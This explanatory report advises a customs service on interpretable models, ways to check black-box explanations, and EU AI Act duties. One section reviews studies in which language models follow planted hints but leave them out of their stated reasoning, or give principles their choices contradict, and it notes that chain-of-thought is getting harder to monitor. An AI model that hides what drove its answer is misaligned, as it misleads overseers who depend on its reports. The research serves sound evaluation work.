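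The asthma pattern was in the GA²M as well. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the term is easier, but the model then treats patients with asthma as if they didn't have it, and the predicted risk is much too low for those who do not go to hospital. Most of the asthma patients in the records had intensive care, so nobody can use the records to work out how much asthma should raise the risk. A doctor would have to choose the value and take responsibility for it.

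Reading the other graphs revealed problems that the original team had missed, and that a team with a black box might never have known to look for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had a strange shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently regarded all such rates as normal and entered zero.

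### Whether a model with 4,456 terms is still intelligible

The readmission model uses 3,956 features and has 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues argue that it is still intelligible because the program can sort the terms by how much they contribute to one patient's prediction, and usually fewer than 100 matter. They show the top six terms for three patients. One patient, with a 93% predicted probability of readmission, had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year and had received large doses of an antibiotic and of a drug for high blood pressure and angina. A doctor can get a fair idea from this of why the patient may come back.

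A short list still leaves out a lot, even for one patient. The six terms listed for this patient add about 1.5 to the score, but raising the predicted risk from the average readmission rate of 9% to 93% takes about 5. More than two-thirds of the increase therefore comes from terms not on the list.

The readmission model is intelligible to a doctor with one patient, but much less so to an auditor who has to check all of it. The pneumonia team rejected the neural networks because it could not search them for more patterns like the asthma one. Searching the readmission model would take 74 hours at one minute per graph, and graphs like the one for heart rate need far longer than a minute. Sorting the terms by overall importance shortens the work, but a term for a rare condition can rank near the bottom even though an error in it could be deadly for the few patients who have that condition. If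 a deployer buys an additive model so that it can be audited, the contract should limit how many terms the model has.

### How much accuracy an intelligible model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, at least for *structured data* (tables whose columns have a clear meaning). In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions. This evidence is one researcher's experience and predates many of today's models.

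*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent comparison of intelligible models, covering 16 methods on 216 real datasets. On the 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a quantity, EBMs ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was not significantly worse on the raw scores, and plain linear models came near the bottom. On the 79 classification datasets, where the model predicts yes or no, EBMs had a slight lead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. Billa and colleagues could not predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best. The port needs a yes-or-no prediction of whether an inspection will find something, so the customs service would have to try several methods on its own records.

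That study compares intelligible models only with each other, not with black boxes. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a new GA²M made of splines on the 300 datasets of TALENT, a public benchmark. The model ranked 11th of 29 on regression and 7th of 32 on classification, with results comparable to those of leading black boxes. But it has a surface for every pair of features. With 20 features, a reader would face 190 surfaces as well as 20 curves, whereas the pneumonia model kept only 10 of its 1,035 possible pairs. The ranking therefore shows how well the additive form can perform, but a version small enough to read might do worse.

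Newer black boxes do better than intelligible models on small tables. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 records and fewer than ten features. TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on artificial tables, had the best average rank, 1.63. An EBM came second with 2.26, ahead of XGBoost, an older and very popular black box, with 3.30. Average ranks show which model tends to do better but not the size of the difference, which a customs service needs to know.

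A model also has to handle cases unlike its training data, such as a new smuggling method. Dimitriadis and colleagues imitated this by using a search program to find a region of each dataset that was hard to predict from the rest, and holding it back for testing. They compared their GA²M with one black box, LightGBM, on 22 regression datasets, using R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. Both models did worse in the unfamiliar region, but the GA²M's R² fell less on 18 of the 22 datasets, and its average advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.006). That average was 0.25, but two datasets on which LightGBM failed badly raised it a lot, and the median was about 0.12. The result is encouraging for intelligible models, but the comparison included only one black box and no yes-or-no predictions.

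On tables, then, the cost in accuracy is often small and sometimes nil, but a buyer cannot assume that it will be nil.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, deployers should use intelligible models rather than black boxes with explanations added. Her first reason is that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would be the same function, so the deployer could use it instead. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which.

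An explanation can predict a black box's outputs well and still misdescribe how it works. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a score that US courts use. Because their model depended on race, they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

The argument matters most to operational users when they have information that the model lacks. As with the dock strike, they cannot tell how far to adjust a score for that information unless they can see what the score already includes. Complex models are also more prone to input errors. COMPAS needs so many inputs that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

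Rudin then shows how little the complexity may achieve. An algorithm called CORELS found a list of three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a county in Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

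With λ = 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, though it took less than a minute on the Florida data. Billa and colleagues found that a similar method for small decision trees took about a hundred times as long to train as the usual one. A physical inspection at the port occupies a team for half a day, so some extra computing time is minor by comparison. Finding staff who know how to build such models may be harder.

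Courts pay for COMPAS even though a rule list may be as good. Rudin argues that this is because nobody can make much money from three published rules, and because the company that sells a score does not suffer when the score is wrong. One proposed remedy would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an intelligible model performs as well. A milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate intelligible methods are on the same task. The customs service can adopt this requirement immediately by putting it in the call for tenders.

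The logical step is weaker than it looks, because a user seldom needs a copy of the whole model. An analyst can ask what a container's score would be with an unknown shipper in place of the known one, and software can answer exactly by rerunning the black box with that one change. The answer holds only for that container. The effect may be large for one container and zero for the next, so the analyst has to ask every time. In a GAM without pair terms, the known-shipper term is −0.6 for every container, so an analyst learns it once. Rerunning the black box therefore meets part of the need, but a ten-minute review may not leave enough time for it.

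Rudin also disagrees with suppliers who defend secrecy as a way to prevent cheating, arguing that a score people can cheat probably measures the wrong things. A borrower who improves a well-designed credit score should also become more creditworthy. This argument is less convincing for customs, where smugglers can adjust the declared price, so the port would still show its model only to analysts and auditors.

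### Images and text

An additive model needs inputs that mean something on their own, such as a container's declared weight. A single pixel of the container's X-ray scan doesn't, so a graph of how it affects the risk would be useless. The same is true of individual words in a freight agent's email. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. But Rudin maintains that designers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy, for instance by having the model compare a new image with earlier cases. Rudin's report of never having needed a black box covers healthcare, criminal justice, energy and financial risk, where much of the data comes in tables.

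The port could let a neural network read the scan and pass a single number, such as the probability of a hidden compartment, to an additive model. Analysts could then see how much the scan contributed to the score, but not why the network gave that number, so the scan term would have the same weakness as the card's route index. This design would still be better than feeding everything into one network, because analysts would be unable to interpret only one term, and they could discount it if they knew the scanner was faulty.

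### Curves that nobody can check

The additive form does not guarantee readable terms. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that the usual GA²M software produces curves and surfaces too irregular for an expert to compare with what is known in the field. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that some of their own plots had pronounced bumps in regions with no data. At the port, a curve for refrigerated goods might rise and fall sharply because of a few inspections.

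Koike's remedy is to use only a few terms and restrict each to a single hill or valley over two features. An illustration on Titanic passenger data uses three terms, one of which raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class. With 15 terms, the restricted model's AUC was within 0.02 of that of an EBM with pair terms on all three yes-or-no datasets. It did worse at predicting quantities, with errors about a quarter larger on California house prices and about a third larger on bicycle rentals. There is a trade-off between accuracy and readability here, even though both models count as intelligible.

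Koike did not test whether people understand the simpler plots better. Other researchers are looking for different simplifications. *FlagGAM* (2026), for example, builds its terms from rules, which would suit a customs service whose staff already think in thresholds.

### Readers who misread the plots

In the pneumonia case, people who knew the subject caught the problem because they looked at a graph and found it odd. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), tested whether data scientists do the same by watching 11 of them examine a model that predicted from census data whether a person had a high income. Six participants had a GAM, and five had a black box with SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features. The researchers had prepared six problems for them to find. In one, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which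 put a sharp spike in the age graph.

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, and only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One participant, who had the GAM, noticed that age 38 had the strongest effect and was "not sure why", but decided that it made sense. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant on a plot for a single prediction. Most respondents still thought the model was ready for deployment.

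The participants build models for a living, so analysts and clinicians are unlikely to do better without training. Even so, survey respondents with the GAM read the plots more accurately and with less mental effort than those with SHAP. When Kaur and colleagues scrambled the feature names so that the explanations made no sense, respondents with the GAM also lost more confidence in the model than those with SHAP. Three of the researchers had helped to write the GAM software, so it would be useful for others to repeat the study.

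*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports more worrying results from a later experiment, in which 119 machine-learning practitioners answered questions about a dataset and a model. Those who had plots, whether from a GAM or from SHAP, spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without any, and their answers were 17% less accurate. They seem to have settled for the first plausible reading. An intelligible model makes it possible to find an asthma term, but someone who knows the subject still has to go through the graphs slowly. At the port, an experienced inspector and a statistician should do this together before the tool goes live, rather than leaving it to an analyst in the middle of a shift.

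### When each choice makes sense

An intelligible model is the better choice when the inputs are columns that staff understand and users often know something that the model does not. Both are true of the port's declarations. The case for it is stronger if past decisions have shaped the records, as intensive care did for asthma patients and police searches did for fined importers, because somebody then has to find and correct the model's misleading terms. The model also needs to be short, and somebody needs time to read all of it, or the deployer will have put effort into readability that nobody uses.

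A black box makes sense for scans, speech and free text, and for tabular data when it is more accurate than an intelligible model by a margin that matters in practice. It is also easier to justify when the deployer can check every prediction cheaply and soon afterwards, since the deployer will then find errors even if nobody understands their cause. The port cannot do this, because it never opens most of the containers it clears.

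Some approaches combine the two. Jia and colleagues used TabPFN to find which features act together, then added those combinations to an EBM as readable terms. This made the EBM more accurate than choosing the combinations in the usual way did. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) suggests another approach, in which users can see how a prediction depends on similar past cases. Analysts might like this, since they already compare a container with ones they remember.

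The customs service can ask each bidder for its best black box and its best short additive model, and test both on the same past inspections. Suppose each model flags 100 of every 10,000 containers, and 20 of the 10,000 contain contraband. If the additive model catches 15 of those and the black box 16, the service must choose between one more seizure per 10,000 containers and a score that analysts can correct when a strike diverts ships or a firm changes hands. If the difference were five seizures, the service would have a strong reason to choose the black box. It would then depend on the supplier's explanations, and would have to check that they describe the model accurately before analysts act on them.

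## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

Suppose the customs service buys the black box, and the supplier's software displays reasons beside each score. A separate program produces those reasons, and how to test them depends on how that program works.

### How the common methods work

A *local surrogate* is a simple model that imitates the black box in the neighbourhood of one case. The best-known program for building them is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe as follows:

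1. Make many variants of the case by switching some of its features off.
2. Run the black box on every variant.
3. Give more weight to the variants that most resemble the original case.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the results.

The fitted model g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, z is a variant, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of the surrogate g are the explanation. In one example, a program that sorted messages into "atheism" and "Christianity" was 94% accurate, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the black box is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing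 the result to the user.

SHAP uses a method from game theory. *Shapley values* divide a payout fairly among the players of a game, and here the players are the features and the payout is the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the credit φᵢ for feature i as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. A feature's credit is the average change in expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. The credits always add up to the difference between the prediction and the *baseline*, the expected output when no features are known. To save time, programs often estimate v(S) as if the features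 were independent, but the features in customs data rarely are.

*Saliency maps* are for images such as the port's X-ray scans. The simplest kind colours each pixel by its gradient, which is how much a tiny change in that pixel would change the score.

A program finds a *counterfactual* by changing the inputs and rerunning the model until the output flips. The result is guaranteed to be true of the model, provided the program reran the real model and not a surrogate. But one output usually has several counterfactuals, and if the screen shows only one, the user doesn't see the rest. Some also describe impossible cases, such as a firm founded last month with forty earlier shipments.

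### Correct credits that omit what the analyst needs

Suppose the black box flags a container only if the consignee changed late and the weight does not match the declaration. The output is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and the baseline is a container with neither feature. Whichever feature the program reveals first adds 0, and the second adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, each feature's credit is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½.

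Another black box might flag a container if either feature is present. Whichever feature is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each again gets ½.

| Rule | Credit for late consignee | Credit for weight mismatch | If the mismatch was a weighing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if both are present | ½ | ½ | The flag clears |
| Flag if either is present | ½ | ½ | The flag stays |

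An analyst who reweighs the container and finds that the scale was faulty needs to know which row applies. Under the first rule, the flag requires both features, so disproving either one clears it. The credits are correct but leave out this important fact, which a counterfactual would supply.

A LIME surrogate that weighted all four combinations of the features equally would also give each feature a coefficient of ½ under both rules. Its output would be off by ¼ on every combination, so an analyst who was shown the fit would at least know that the surrogate doesn't match the model exactly.

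The baseline can also mislead. Suppose 90% of containers show a weight mismatch because the port's scales are bad, 10% have a late change of consignee, and the two are independent. Measured against the average container, the consignee then gets a credit of 0.855 under the first rule, and the weight gets only 0.055. An analyst short of time would look into the consignee and ignore the weight, although disproving the mismatch would still clear the flag.

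### Randomising the model

An explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing an image network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrawing the saliency maps each time. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM changed. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

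Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with randomly shuffled labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

People cannot reliably do this check by eye. With two other methods, a bird's outline was still visible after many layers had been randomised, even though the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero when the researchers included whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction. At the port, a map that traces the edges of a suspicious crate would look convincing whatever the network had learned.

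*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticised the test, finding that its results depend on the task. Guided BackProp passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. A failure is therefore a reason to repeat the test on the port's own scans, and a pass shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. Researchers still use the test, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

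### Comparing two methods

A deployer without access to the weights can run two explanation methods on the same prediction and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees counted it as disagreement if the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or differed on whether a feature raised or lowered the score. They did not compare the raw numbers, which are on different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. If LIME and SHAP each list three features as reasons for a flag, and two are the same, their feature agreement is 2/3.

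Users have no good way to settle such disagreements. In a separate study of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses described either using an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing what to do, and an analyst with ten minutes per container will not do better.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since a Shapley value and a counterfactual describe different things. Methods can also agree when both are wrong, as in the example above, where LIME and SHAP agree perfectly but miss the rule. Lundberg and Lee point out that these two and several other methods all express a prediction as a sum of contributions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between methods a target in training the model. If a supplier does this, high agreement scores are no longer independent evidence that its explanations are correct.

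### Planting a known cause

Explanations of a real black-box model are hard to check because nobody knows which features the model relied on. A tester can instead create cases where the deciding feature is known, such as images in which one known object determines the label. A good saliency map highlights that object and ignores the others.

At the port, the supplier could add a meaningless code to old declarations, change the labels so that the code determines them, and train a copy of the model on these altered declarations. The tester would remove the code from some declarations to confirm that the copy's output changes, then check whether the code appears in the explanations. This is the most direct of the three tests, but a planted cause is usually simpler than a real one. An explanation method that finds a single decisive code may miss two features that affect the output only in combination,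 so the supplier should also plant such a pair.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can write reasons for its own output. For example, it might read a declaration and the related emails, then recommend an inspection and give reasons for the recommendation. Many models also produce a *chain of thought*, which is text that works through the problem before the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the persuasiveness of such text *plausibility*, to distinguish it from faithfulness.

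Researchers usually test these explanations by asking the model a question, then asking it again with an added hint that points to a different answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasons mention the hint.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with 100 medical exam questions and three commercial models from 2025. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer in 74% of cases, Claude 4.1 Opus in 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did. In a second experiment, each reasoning step had to quote the part of the question that supported it. The researchers then blanked out one quoted part at a time, and the answer changed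 for only about 10% of the steps. This is weaker evidence, because several facts can each be enough to support an answer, as with the port's "either" rule. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their method gives a lower bound.

Users are much more likely to see a model's admission that it used a hint if they read the chain of thought as well as the final answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. An analyst who sees just the recommendation and a short justification would miss most of these admissions. A stricter measure, applied to the cases where a hint had changed the answer, gave admission rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. The rate also depended on the judge. One language model found an admission in 69.7% of all such cases,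 while a combination of keyword rules and three other models found one in 82.6%. A supplier that quotes a single faithfulness figure should say how it counted admissions.

Where a hint appears also affects whether a model discloses its influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave fifteen open-weight models signs of a user's preferences, such as political leaning, sometimes in the user's message and sometimes, in identical words, in material retrieved by a software tool. When an answer followed the preference, all fifteen models were less likely to state that they had tailored it if the preference came from retrieved material. They were also less likely to state this if they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source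 narrowed the gap between messages and retrieved material for seven models but widened it for four. The port's model would get most of its information from documents, so a test that puts hints only in the analyst's question would make its explanations look more complete than they are.

These studies follow a design that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable.

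One objection to the planted-hint test, made in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), is that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an incomplete account is not necessarily a false one. For an analyst, though, an omission can be just as harmful as a false account if the missing item decided the recommendation. Another objection is that hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) answers this by finding unfaithful reasoning without them, for example when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. The customs service could ask in separate sessions whether container A is riskier than B and whether B is riskier than A. If the model confidently said yes both times, at least one set of reasons did not determine the answer.

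More favourable evidence comes from a test of whether explanations help someone predict the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judge cases such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other language models then predicted the answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The measure is

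gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30% of the possible improvement. The measured gains were between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, so they seem to contain some information that the other models lack. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer, with a rate of about 7% for the leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 declined to swerve a car when swerving would have saved four men but killed four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

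The two kinds of result are compatible, because an explanation can omit one influence and still describe others well. The predictors in this study were not people, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test with human participants, which is closer to what a deployer needs.

Visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Deployers also may not see all of that reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries of the reasoning, while Anthropic could return the full text, a summary or nothing, with a default that varied by model. Because a summary is a further account, it needs to be checked separately.

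### What looking inside the model adds

If a model's own account is incomplete, inspecting its internal numbers may reveal what is missing. One technique is a *probe*, a small program trained to detect whether a network's internal numbers contain a given piece of information. Young mentions studies that used probes to look for information the chain of thought left out about whether an answer was correct. At the port, a probe might reveal that the network can infer an importer's nationality although no one entered it as a feature.

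This would be a good reason to investigate, but it would not show that nationality affected any score. To find that out, someone has to alter the information and see whether the output changes. The work also requires the model's weights, which is why Afolabi and colleagues could not do it with their commercial models. A deployer with an open-weight model and specialist staff can use probes to investigate a particular suspicion, and others can ask the supplier or an outside laboratory to do so. For now, inspection cannot replace testing explanations from the outside, and it does not produce anything for an analyst to read on shift.

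### Why a false explanation can be worse than none

An explanation meant to reach common ground should leave both parties attending to the same features for the same reasons. Suppose a black-box model flagged a container because its consignee was changed late, but the screen gives the weight mismatch as the reason. The analyst reweighs the container, finds that the scale was wrong and releases it. The analyst has challenged the explanation, as Baber and colleagues recommend, but has refuted a reason the model never used. Without an explanation, the analyst would have known that the reason was missing and might have checked the consignee too.

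The error also spreads when the analyst tells the supervisor that the tool overreacts to faulty scales, and the next shift starts to discount its flags. As with the training officer's story about fined importers, everyone agrees and nobody asks again. Without an explanation, people would have seen that one was missing, and someone might have looked for it. Mayne and colleagues' measure allows for this harm, since the gain is negative when people or programs predict the model's behavior less accurately with the explanation than without it.

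A deployer may still have reason to keep imperfect explanations. The average gain in that study was positive for all 18 models. If 93 explanations in 100 help and 7 mislead, whether to keep them depends on what a misled analyst does and whether anything on the screen helps to identify the 7. Finding out whether accurate explanations improve decisions requires separate tests with users.

### Checks to require, and how they fail

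The customs service can put the following six checks in the contract. The first, third, fifth and sixth require only the ability to run the model and its explanation software on chosen inputs. The supplier would have to do the second and fourth while customs staff watch.

| Check | What the tester does | A failed check at the port |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Removes the features that the explanation names, singly and together, and runs the model again | The screen blames the price and the route, but the score is the same without them |
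| Randomised weights | Runs the explanation method on a copy of the model with random weights | The map highlights the same crate as before |
| Second method | Compares the top three features and whether each raises or lowers the score | One method has a past fine raising the score, the other has it lowering the score, and the supplier cannot say why |
| Planted cause | Trains a copy in which an invented code, or a pair of codes, decides the label | The explanations mention price and origin but not the code |
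| Planted hint | Adds a wrong recommendation to the question in some cases and to an attached document in others | The model follows the recommendation and cites only the declaration |
| Prediction | Asks staff to predict the output for an altered case, with and without the explanation | They predict worse with it |

Misleading explanations may be uncommon, so a small test can miss them. If 7% of explanations are misleading, a test of 20 randomly chosen cases has a 23% chance of including none (0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.23), while a test of 60 has about a 1% chance. The tester should also include the kinds of container that analysts find hardest.

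No single check is enough. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses three measures for language models because each captures a different aspect of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same explanations. The contract should therefore state in advance which failures matter. If the explanations fail the rerun check, the customs service should take them off the screen until the supplier has fixed them. It can show the model's inputs instead, with a button that reruns the model with one input changed, so that an analyst who has found a faulty scale can see whether the flag clears.

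## Reading the supplier's documentation against the law and standards

The customs service can run most of those checks only once it has the software. Until then it has the supplier's documents, typically a technical description, a manual and some test results. These are the easiest way to learn things that testing may never reveal, such as where the training records came from and which uses the supplier advises against. They cannot show whether the results hold at this port, whether last night's price list loaded or whether an analyst understands the screen. Documents provide transparency about how a system was made, but intelligibility still depends on the reader, and an analyst who disagrees with a manual needs a person to raise it with.

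### Model cards and instructions for use

A *model card* is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), with nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The "factors" are the groups, instruments and conditions across which performance might vary, and the card should give separate results for each. In their sample card for a program that detects smiles, the share of "smiling" predictions that were wrong was much higher for older men than for other groups, a difference that an overall figure would have hidden.

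A model card describes a model, but the port's analysts use a system that also includes a price list, a threshold and a queue on a screen. *Instructions for use* cover the system. The EU's AI Act requires them for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers certain listed uses and products. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions must contain. Some items are always required, and others only "where applicable", "where relevant" or "when appropriate".

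| Required content | Unconditional? | What the port would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Who the provider is and how to reach it | Yes | A contact who can answer questions about the score |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Whether it includes clearing containers automatically |
| Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and known or foreseeable circumstances that affect them | Yes | Results by type of goods, and the effect of a stale price list |
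| Circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse | Yes | The risk of treating low scores as proof that a container is safe |
| Technical means of explaining an output | No | The method behind the reasons on the screen |
| Performance for specific groups of people | No | Error rates by importers' nationality |
| Specifications for inputs, and facts about the training and test data | No | How the software treats a blank field |
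| Information for interpreting the output | No | Whether 0.7 is a calibrated probability |
| Changes planned at the first conformity assessment | If there are any | The schedule for retraining |
| Human oversight measures | Yes | How an analyst overrides a score |
| Hardware, expected lifetime and maintenance | Yes | How often the price list needs updating |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs | No | Whether the port can reproduce last Wednesday's scores |

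Several of the items that matter most to an analyst are conditional, so a supplier can argue that they don't apply. The item on explanations covers only a system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining an output, so a supplier could satisfy it by describing a feature whose explanations are false. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques as a way to meet this requirement. The customs service would still need to rerun the model to find out whether the reasons on its screen actually produced the output.

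Article 13 also requires the system's operation to be transparent enough for *deployers* to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A statistician at headquarters might be able to do this with a manual that is useless to an operator on shift.

### Average accuracy without the conditions for failure

Suppliers commonly report one average and leave out the conditions under which the tool fails. Suppose the port's supplier reports a recall of 75% and a precision of 15%. Both figures are correct, but they combine two very different kinds of container:

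| | Dry | Refrigerated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Containers with contraband | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Flagged | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Flagged, with contraband | 144 | 6 | 150 |
| Precision | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Recall | 90% | 15% | 75% |
| Share with contraband, all containers | 0.18% | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| Share with contraband, unflagged containers | 0.02% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

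If a dry container has no flag, its chance of holding contraband is about a tenth of what it was before screening, but for a refrigerated container the missing flag makes little difference. An analyst wouldn't learn this from experience, because precision (the share of flags that turn out right) is the same for both kinds, and the missed containers never reach the queue.

Article 13 may not fully solve this problem. Its item on accuracy unconditionally includes the circumstances that may affect accuracy, but only those that are "known and foreseeable", and a supplier that never tested refrigerated goods may honestly know of no weakness there. Inspectors rarely opened such containers, so there may be too few results to calculate recall. The customs service should therefore ask for the number of cases behind every figure. "Not tested" is an acceptable entry in a table of results, and far better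 than an average that hides the lack of testing.

A similar difficulty arises if the supplier measured its 75% at three other ports where few goods arrive refrigerated. Given the recalls in the table, the same tool would have a lower average recall at a port that handles twice as many refrigerated containers.

### What the deployer and its staff would have to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

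- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

These statements describe what people can do, so they come closer to intelligibility than most of Article 13 does, but they are hard to verify from documentation alone. A supplier might cite a sentence in the manual that warns of automation bias, but an analyst can be fully aware of the bias and still have no way to tell which scores are wrong.

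*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that separate requirements cover risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14, on human oversight, is aimed especially at risks that persist despite those requirements and is not meant to make up for a bad tool.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's own duties. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, tell the provider and the authorities about risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if following the instructions may create such a risk. Employers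 must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Public authorities must not use a high-risk system that should be in the EU's register but isn't.

The duty to follow the instructions gives the supplier's wording legal weight. If the manual reads "the user shall verify every output independently", the customs service cannot comply for the thousands of containers that clear automatically, so by signing for the tool it would accept a duty it is certain to breach. A lawyer and a shift supervisor should read the instructions together before the purchase, because the lawyer will recognise the obligation and the supervisor will know whether anyone can meet it.

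Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Logs kept for six months would still be available for the appeal described earlier, which came after three months, but not for the defence analysts who had to answer questions three years later. The port should base the period on how long importers have to appeal.

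### What an importer could ask

The Act gives some people affected by a decision a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III and applies when a deployer bases a decision on a system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

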